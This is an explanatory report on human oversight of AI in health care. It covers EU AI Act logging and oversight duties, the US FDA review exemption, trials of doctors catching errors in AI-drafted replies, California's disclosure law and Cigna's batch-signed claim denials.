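# Human oversight of AI in health care: logging, user feedback and expert review

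## What the EU AI Act requires, and how US device rules differ

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements by which people can understand, check, correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, makes some forms of human oversight a legal duty and divides the duties between providers and deployers. The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", according to the definition reproduced by the law firm Taylor Wessing, which in health care usually means a hospital or clinic. A patient at home who asks a chatbot about a rash is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

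Nearly all of the oversight duties apply only to systems the Act classifies as "high-risk". A hospital therefore has to determine a tool's class before it can tell whether it must keep logs, monitor the tool or assign staff to oversee it.

### How a health system becomes high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Under the EU's device regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. Makers certify devices in the lowest class themselves, so AI in that class is not high-risk on this basis.

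In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, excludes AI that serves only user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In hospitals, much of this AI may still count as a safety component, because even a convenience feature can hurt a patient if it leaves an allergy out of a summary.

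The other route is the list of uses in Annex III. The list includes emergency patient triage, systems that public authorities use to decide who may receive health services, and systems that insurers use to price health cover. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning before sale and give it to the authorities on request. Providers cannot make this argument for systems that profile individuals, and a triage tool that ranks patients by their symptoms probably does.

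In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) classify AI for diagnostic imaging, clinical decision support and triage as high-risk. They put a chatbot that gives general health information in the "limited risk" class, where the main duty is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The chatbot falls outside device law because its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anyone, and Annex III has no entry for health information.

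They also put symptom checkers on hospital websites in the limited-risk class, which seems too lenient. They note that the status of medical software depends on the purpose its manufacturer intends. Telling a user that her rash is probably eczema looks a lot like diagnosis, even if the app runs on the same model as one that only explains eczema.

A hospital can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it changes a tool's purpose, for example by setting a general chatbot to triage patients. The original maker must then hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. The 2026 amendments release the maker from these obligations if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Makers of general chatbots therefore have a reason to put this restriction in their terms. A hospital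 that ignored it would still have to meet the design duties, but would have no right to the documents it needs to do so.

### What the maker owes and what the hospital owes

| Duty | Article | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it records events automatically | 12 | Provider |
| Build it so that people can understand, override and stop it | 14 | Provider |
| Keep the logs for at least six months | 19, 26 | Provider and hospital, each for the logs it controls |
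| Assign competent overseers with authority | 26 | Hospital |
| Monitor the system in use and suspend it if it presents a risk | 26 | Hospital |
| Collect and analyse performance data after sale | 72 | Provider |
| Report serious incidents | 73, 26 | Provider to the authorities; hospital to the provider first, then to the authorities |

The Act addresses logging most directly. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The records must help people spot situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the hospital monitor the system in use.

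The article does not list what a medical system must record. It does so for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by face. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. The maker of a diagnostic tool could arguably comply by logging timestamps, version changes and error codes, without recording what the clinician saw and did next.

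The stricter reading of Article 12, under which a diagnostic tool must record its outputs, is better because the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and it is hard to see how anyone could monitor the tool without that record. This reading is still an inference from the text. A hospital would have to ask for a full interaction log with the input, output, version and human response.

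Providers must keep only the logs under their control, according to the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, and the European Commission's *Article 26* limits deployers' duty in the same way. When a vendor hosts the tool on its own servers, the hospital may control few of the logs and so have to keep few. Logs must be kept for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A missed tumour can take longer than that to be discovered, so six months looks hard to defend as "appropriate" for a cancer-screening tool.

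The design duty comes next. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
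- halt it through a stop button or a similar procedure.

The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the hospital to carry out. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so software that acts alone may comply if staff watch it and can step in. The Act requires case-by-case verification only for remote biometric identification, not for uses such as reading mammograms. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

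Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and stop using the system.

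Those duties fall on the hospital whatever the vendor promised, which hospitals may not expect. An adviser who prepares deployers for the Act, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception and finds that organisations often lack evidence of how they use, monitor and log their systems.

The same article does not require the overseer of a medical system to be a clinician. It sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee and no minimum time per case, and it expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital that gave one nurse ten thousand outputs a day to review would struggle to show that it had provided "necessary support", but a regulator would have to base its case on that phrase.

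### Incidents, and the errors that nobody has to report

*Article 72* of the Act requires providers to monitor their AI systems after they go on the market. Providers must have a documented process that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data throughout a system's lifetime, so that they can check whether it still meets the Act's requirements.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may file an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter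 the system in a way that could compromise the investigation.

The hospital must inform the provider "immediately". Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that this means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an indirect link between the system and the harm is enough to establish causation under the draft, which gives an incorrect medical analysis as an example.

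For medical devices, though, Article 73 limits reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. If an AI device misses a stroke and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports the death under the device regulation, which has its own vigilance system. The EU did this to avoid double reporting, and patients are no worse off as long as the device rules work. However, the AI Act's incident records will be a poor source of information about clinical harm.

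Less serious errors do not reach the authorities by this route. The European Commission (2025) notes in its draft guidance that the Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident", and contains no duty to report the latter. A wrong dose that a pharmacist catches in time may be the most useful thing a provider could learn about, but nobody has to report it unless it reveals a risk that triggers the hospital's separate duty to warn.

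### User reports and periodic clinician review

None of these articles explicitly requires a feedback channel, a route by which patients or clinicians can report a bad output to someone who must act on it. The closest is Article 72, under which the provider's data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, so user reports are one permitted source. The definition of post-market monitoring, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, covers efforts to "collect and review experience gained from the use" of a system. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose is for providers to learn from that experience and correct faults in time.

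A provider that gave nurses and patients no way to report a bad answer would arguably have trouble showing that it collects experience of use actively and systematically. But it could reply that it analyses usage data and error rates automatically, which the text does not clearly rule out. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027, and could mention user reports there. The template is voluntary, however, according to the amending regulation's preamble.

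According to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, affected people, including patients, may complain to a market surveillance authority and may obtain an explanation of individual decisions based on Annex III systems. The right to an explanation does not extend to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A complaint concerns a breach of the law, and is a slow way to tell a developer that its chatbot gave the wrong dose of paracetamol.

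The argument that the Act requires clinicians to review medical content periodically is even weaker. Article 14 concerns oversight while the system is in use, and a technician could do the analysis under Article 72. Neither article requires a qualified person to reread the system's advice every quarter or after a model update. Device law comes closer, because manufacturers must keep a device's clinical evaluation up to date throughout its life. However, that evaluation assesses clinical data about the product, which is different from having doctors read a sample of what it told patients.

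A company might tell a hospital that it logs interactions, lets users report problems and has clinicians review the content. Only the logging claim describes what the law requires, and only partly. User reporting could plausibly be read as part of the monitoring duty. Clinician review is a voluntary promise unless a contract or another law makes it binding.

### When the duties start

As of December 2026, the duties in Article 26 do not yet apply to hospitals. They were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and guides from earlier in the year, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give that date. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, in a package that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council adopted the package as Regulation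 (EU) 2026/1744.

The new dates depend on why a system is classed as high-risk. The requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Lawmakers said they changed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the Act.

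The amendment did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. They probably have no practical effect yet, because they concern "high-risk" systems and the rules that define that class are on hold. The delay for high-risk systems did not cover the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, so a general health chatbot must meet its main obligation sooner than a triage tool must meet most of its own.

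A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a maker who has sold at least one unit by then can keep selling the same model with no extra obligations. A triage tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the logging that a rival launched a month later must have. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. That deadline may apply to many tools in public hospitals, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

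The amendments also let the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the Act apply to medical devices where device law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. The articles cover automatic logging, design for oversight and the provider's retention of logs, but they don't include Article 26, which requires hospitals to retain logs and assign overseers. A hospital could therefore keep those duties while the maker's matching duties move into device law, which will only work if device law requires the same logs and controls. The amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection, but nobody can judge whether this condition is met until the Commission publishes its list.

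### The American test: can the clinician check the basis?

The United States has no general counterpart to the AI Act. For clinical software, the main federal question is whether a product is a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates those. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software, and human review is central to that exemption.

Software is not classed as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline. It must support or give recommendations to a health professional. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software for decisions about an individual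 patient.

A program that recommends a blood thinner may qualify for the exemption if it shows the guideline, the patient's kidney function and the rule that connects them, because a doctor can then check the reasoning. A program that gives only a risk score from a model she cannot inspect is much less likely to qualify. Software that reads X-rays does not qualify, even if it explains its results. Software that advises patients directly doesn't either, because the advice does not go through a professional. In 2026 the FDA issued guidance that interprets the exemption's four conditions but cannot change them.

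Human review has nearly opposite legal roles in the EU and the United States. In the EU, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and a clear explanation does not exempt a diagnostic tool from device law. In the United States, software can fall outside device law if its users can review the basis for its recommendations. Its maker then does not need FDA premarket review or have to file device incident reports, and no federal device rule requires the maker to log the software's recommendations or the hospital to name someone to oversee it. State law addresses some specific uses, including through California's rules on AI-written patient messages and on insurers, and Utah's waiver for prescription renewals.

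The American test also depends on an opportunity to review, and does little to establish whether anyone takes it. A doctor with forty messages to clear can have the guideline on her screen and never open it. Language models can also produce a fluent rationale for almost any recommendation. That rationale may not be how the model arrived at the recommendation, so a clinician who reads it carefully may still not have reviewed the actual basis.

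### Can a law require attention?

The European rules face the same objection. A legislator can require a stop button, a training course and a log, but cannot make a tired radiologist look at the scan before agreeing with the software. Article 14 comes closest, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a warning in the manual might satisfy that. Overseers who know about the bias may still fail to resist it at the end of a shift.

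*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft put little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming automation bias in a statute. They find that the Act leaves important normative decisions to developers and users, and think effective safeguards will need more empirical research on how people and AI systems interact. In medical ethics, Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgment, which the formal presence of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each output before it takes effect, does not provide.

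Still, the law can address some causes of poor oversight. A reviewer may approve outputs too readily because she was never taught where the system fails, or because overriding it needs a manager's signature. Article 26 addresses both problems by requiring training and authority, and the "necessary support" it requires could include enough time to do the work. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In 2026, lawmakers softened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, so providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a given level. This weakens the argument somewhat, but lawmakers kept the stricter wording for overseers of high-risk systems.

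This seems right but incomplete. Training and authority help reviewers who are unable to object much more than those who could object but have stopped looking. To identify the latter, a hospital would need evidence of their behaviour, but the Act does not require measures such as how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they override the system or whether they catch errors planted as a test.

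In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a contributor to the Commission's Futurium forum asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode a confident recommendation, what she saw on the screen and which version of the model produced it. The Act requires the hospital to keep its logs for at least six months, but Article 12 does not list what a medical system must record, so the logs may never have included those details.

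## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients in the United States often write to their doctors through a patient portal, a website or app linked to their medical record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* reports that nearly 90% of US health systems offer one, and that message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since. Clinicians often answer these messages outside working hours. To reduce this work, more than 100 health systems use software that drafts replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

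The software sends the patient's message to the model, in some versions with extracts from the record, and the model's draft reply appears in the clinician's usual inbox. The clinician can edit the draft, send it unchanged or write a new reply. This is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, because nothing reaches the patient until the clinician presses send. Most live pilots ran in Epic, a widely used medical record system, and often used OpenAI's GPT-4 with the hospital's own customisation, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

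A doctor can send an AI-drafted reply in a second, but checking it first means reading the patient's message closely, confirming drugs and recent results in the record, and considering what the draft left out. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to find, because a fluent draft may answer the wrong question without containing a false statement.

Checking a draft carefully can also use up the time it was supposed to save. The scoping review found that clinicians in the live pilots used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. Many felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing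 a reply themselves, though they had not yet timed any doctors. A doctor who saves a lot of time with drafts may therefore be checking them lightly, and a hospital that judged the tool by minutes saved would be encouraging light checking.

### Errors planted in an inbox

Biro and colleagues tested how doctors check AI drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

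The average doctor missed about two thirds of the four errors in AI-drafted replies to patients, and at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, and five noticed the one in the reply about the sick child. Medical Economics reports that 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unedited.

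If at least 65% of doctors missed each error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, at least a fifth edited the draft and still left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. Researchers and hospitals commonly measure how much clinicians change the drafts, and by that measure these doctors would count as active reviewers. Even an interaction log that records every edit can't show whether a doctor compared the draft with the patient's symptoms.

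During the session, 19 of the 20 doctors sent at least one reply with an error. In a survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

The study was small, and nobody's health depended on the replies. It had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their replies from scratch. Some doctors might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without an AI draft, so the study measures how well doctors check drafts but cannot establish that the drafts made doctors worse.

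Another limit is the study's error rate. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were flawed, which is probably a much higher share than in a real inbox. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine, and people's attention tends to fade over long stretches of monitoring anyway. If so, doctors would miss a larger share of a more accurate model's errors. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 drafts contain a serious error and doctors miss two thirds of them, so about 67 reach patients. If a better model makes only 50 such errors but doctors miss nine in ten, 45 reach patients. In this invented example, the better model halves the number of errors in drafts but reduces the number that reach patients by only about a third.

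### Wrong advice for trained doctors

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues gives better evidence that bad advice does damage, though it tested diagnosis rather than messages. They ran it in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

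Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. They gave points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

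Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the whole adjusted loss came from those three, doctors lost about 28 points on each, a large loss given that they were free to ignore the advice.

The control group had good AI advice and no group worked without AI, so part of the gap between the groups could come from missing out on correct help rather than from being misled. The trial also had no untrained doctors, so the 20 hours of training may have helped somewhat. But the training did not make the doctors immune to bad advice, which is a problem for rules like the EU's that rely heavily on training overseers.

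Experience seems to give doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which more training also sharply reduced automation bias among radiology residents, but the sample was small.

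Bad advice from a person can have a similar effect. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, which found that wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist. "Automation bias" may therefore be partly a general tendency to accept plausible suggestions, which would make it harder to fix by teaching doctors about AI.

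By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found little sign in a live trial that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Researchers could do little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is reassuring about copying in a real clinic. But nobody had planted errors for the doctors to catch, and these doctors still had to write their own notes, whereas a doctor given a drafted reply can send it unchanged.

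### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

One remedy is to make doctors record their own judgement before they see the AI's answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this sequence with 46 doctors in dermatology. The doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by almost five to one.

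However, the doctor gave up her correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where she started out right and the AI was wrong. She did so in 15 of the 23 cases where she thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where she thought none did.

This complicates the American rule that software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. The doctors in this study reviewed the basis and sometimes came to believe something false as a result. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a related finding by Jabbour and colleagues that visual explanations did not remove the harm that biased AI advice did to clinicians' accuracy.

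Chanda and colleagues did not test the opposite order, so their results cannot show how much answering first helped. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders by assigning 70 US doctors to see the AI's analysis of a case either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of less than about ten points. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

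That result seems to count against judging first only on average accuracy, and the model was usually right, so deferring to it raises the average. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so the trial did not test what doctors do when the model is wrong, which a hospital needs to know if it wants them to catch the rare dangerous error.

Having doctors judge first had a side effect. They pasted their answers into the system, and the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's output 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the AI did. A doctor who goes first may therefore mistake what is mostly her own opinion for an independent second one. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulations of the same problem, in which researchers gave a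 model either an expert's view of the case or a deliberately poor one. There seems to be a simple fix, which is to have the model produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

Another remedy is to warn doctors about particular outputs. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried this with 72 doctors trained in AI in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. All the doctors received ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, with clinically significant errors in three of them. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. The researchers calculated the score and traffic-light rating from the ratings of three other language models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

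This is the most encouraging result here, because it leaves doctors in charge and shows them where to look. But planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than natural ones, because several models could make the same natural error. A green light beside a wrong answer might then have the same effect as the supportive citations in the dermatology study.

There is no obvious way to apply any of these remedies to a busy inbox. Doctors in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case. A doctor who had to write down her own view of every message first would have done most of the work of replying and would hardly need the draft. A hospital could ask for less before showing the draft, such as a yes or no on whether the patient needs urgent care. That question would at least have targeted the blood clot and the sick child in Biro's simulation.

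### California's exemption for reviewed messages

In California, a doctor's check of an AI-drafted message has legal effect. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since 1 January 2025 according to the law firm BCLP, covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters. Each message must carry a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The law does not cover messages about appointments or bills, and the state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over doctors who break it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2024).

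Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. In August 2024, the Medical Board of California (2024) listed this exemption among recent amendments to the bill. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, a summary in a database of AI laws, lists "artificial intelligence", "generative artificial intelligence" and "patient clinical information" among the terms the law defines, but does not mention a definition of "read and reviewed".

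On an ordinary reading of California's exemption, a doctor who opens a draft, skims it and presses send has read and reviewed it. In Biro's simulation, 15 of the 20 doctors failed to catch the reply that treated ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. In California, the child's parents could have received that reply under the doctor's name, with no sign that a machine wrote it and no instructions for reaching a person. The disclaimer might have made them more suspicious. The exemption therefore removes a reason for patients to double-check a reply, even though nobody measures how well the doctor reviewed it.

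The exemption has a reasonable defence. A doctor who approves a message takes responsibility for it, and patients may care more about that than about who wrote the first draft. Patients would also soon stop reading a disclaimer that appeared on every message. The law gives clinics that dislike the disclaimer a reason to have a clinician review each message, and a review that catches a third of serious errors is better than no review.

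But the incentive is weak, since adding a sentence to a message takes very little effort. AB 3030 allows a clinic to send AI-written clinical advice that no clinician has seen, as long as the clinic labels it. The law is mainly about transparency, so it isn't evidence that someone is checking the replies. Lawmakers could have tied the exemption to some proof of quality, for instance by asking clinics to test now and then whether their reviewers catch errors. Perhaps they didn't because this would have made a short disclosure rule much more demanding.

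### The dispute over the doctor as safeguard

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, considers physician oversight essential for any use of AI in patient care. Timothy Burdick, a doctor on the Dartmouth research team, told Today's Hospitalist that he does not foresee a portal answering patients without a clinician editing the reply first. Critics mostly agree that doctors should be involved, but they object to relying on them so heavily.

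Price (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that regulators leave too much to "the individual provider in the room". He thinks this provider is poorly prepared for the job and often has no time for it. In an interview with Michigan Law, he adds that the provider is often not there at all. A town without an ophthalmologist, for example, gains nothing from a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs one to check it.

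In the short term, he advises telling clinicians exactly what to check and supporting them in doing it. In the long run, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he wants regulators to test AI systems with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' output once they are in use.

The experiments support his diagnosis. They also suggest that lack of time is not the only problem, because the doctors in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case and 20 hours of training, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. His long-term plan gets some support from Everett and colleagues, who found no significant difference between the AI's score alone (87%) and the average score of doctors working with it.

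However, those were written cases that supplied the relevant facts. A patient writing to her doctor may leave out an important fact that a doctor who knows her might think to ask about. Audits can reveal that 1% of replies are dangerous, but usually too late for the patients who received them. And if a hospital does find a pattern, Price himself points out in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that it has no obvious way to share the information with others. For inboxes, the numbers support adding audits while keeping the doctor's review, since doctors stop some errors before they reach patients.

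Abulibdeh and colleagues argue in a June 2026 *Lancet* viewpoint, excerpted in *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026), that human-in-the-loop oversight works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". Their reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequities at great scale, that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer will miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from properly questioning the output. They want communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and liability to move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

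"Symbolic" describes the checking by doctors who sent dangerous drafts unchanged fairly well, but it is too strong for the practice as a whole. Doctors caught roughly a third of the errors in Biro's simulation, and in the dermatology study they kept their correct answer about two thirds of the time when the AI was wrong. The first two reasons may be right, but these experiments can't show whether they are. None of the reported results compares error-catching across groups of patients, so a hospital worried about differences between groups would have to run its own test.

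If most doctors miss a planted error, it is hard to call the miss one doctor's negligence, and the hospital and vendor are better able to prevent the next one. This argument about liability does not depend on the exact miss rate. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *BMJ*, 2026) similarly argues that review by clinicians shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. But moving all liability away from doctors could weaken their reason to read the drafts, so sharing it seems better than transferring it completely.

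In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data, calls for ongoing human engagement wherever patients receive care and says that "Clinician checks output" is not enough. It wants people with relevant expertise to have power in four "loops": designing the tool, using it with patients, deciding whether to deploy it, and monitoring and updating it afterwards.

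Keeping the doctor's review and having someone check how well she does it fits the evidence best. According to the document, people generally see AI as lower-risk when a clinician reviews its output before it reaches the patient, while autonomous systems should face the strictest regulation. But if the clinician misses two thirds of serious errors, her review should make regulation only modestly less strict.

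AMIA also does not say how a hospital should measure how well doctors review the drafts. The most direct way would be to copy Biro and colleagues by putting a few flawed test drafts into the real inbox each month, blocking them from reaching patients, and counting how many the doctors catch. Doctors might resent the tests, and each one would take a little of their time. The hospital would also have to decide in advance what miss rate would make it switch the drafts off, and AMIA does not propose one.

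## Insurance doctors signing off automated denials

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, rejected claims without opening the patient's file, according to a 2023 investigation by the newsrooms ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, which made it appear that they had done this review.

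Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The company listed tests and treatments, along with the diagnoses for which it considered each one necessary. When a doctor's office billed for a listed test, software compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code, and Cigna paid if they matched. If they didn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Medical directors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit," and said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

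In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal documents. That comes to about 100 hours, less than a third of what one full-time doctor works in two months. Three doctors together handled more than 260,000 claims in what seems to be the same period. Spending two minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken about 10,000 hours, or nearly 30 doctors working on them full-time.

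### What the signature certified

One of the denial letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. It had a medical director's signature and said that his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", although the test had found a deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, even though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found it justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

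Former employees told ProPublica that medical directors saw no patient records and used no medical judgement, although anyone who received that letter would assume that a doctor had considered the case. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said PxDx claims were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

Cigna disputes this in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients. It says its medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". But Cigna does not say there that they read the patient's medical record. Even by its account, directors who signed a denial confirmed little more than the code mismatch the software had already found.

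Cigna made the medical judgement earlier, when it decided what to put on the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage. Staff estimated that Cigna would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and save about $2.4 million, and the company added the test. Cigna could reasonably argue that experts should weigh the evidence on a test once rather than for every claim. However, a list cannot allow for circumstances that Cigna did not foresee, and the main reason to have a doctor review each denial is to catch those cases.

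### Cigna's reply, and why a matching rule matters for AI

Cigna (2023) says PxDx speeds up payments to doctors. On a page about the process, Cigna adds that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that 94% of the claims are paid automatically, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill patients for denied claims. In Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says it sends a doctor no more than 50 claims at a time, which matches the former doctor's account. In court, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, but the scheduling report contains no other figure.

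Most of these points concern how much harm PxDx could do. An unpaid $350 bill is much less serious than a refused operation, but the fact that Cigna pays 94% of claims automatically doesn't show how its doctors reviewed the rest.

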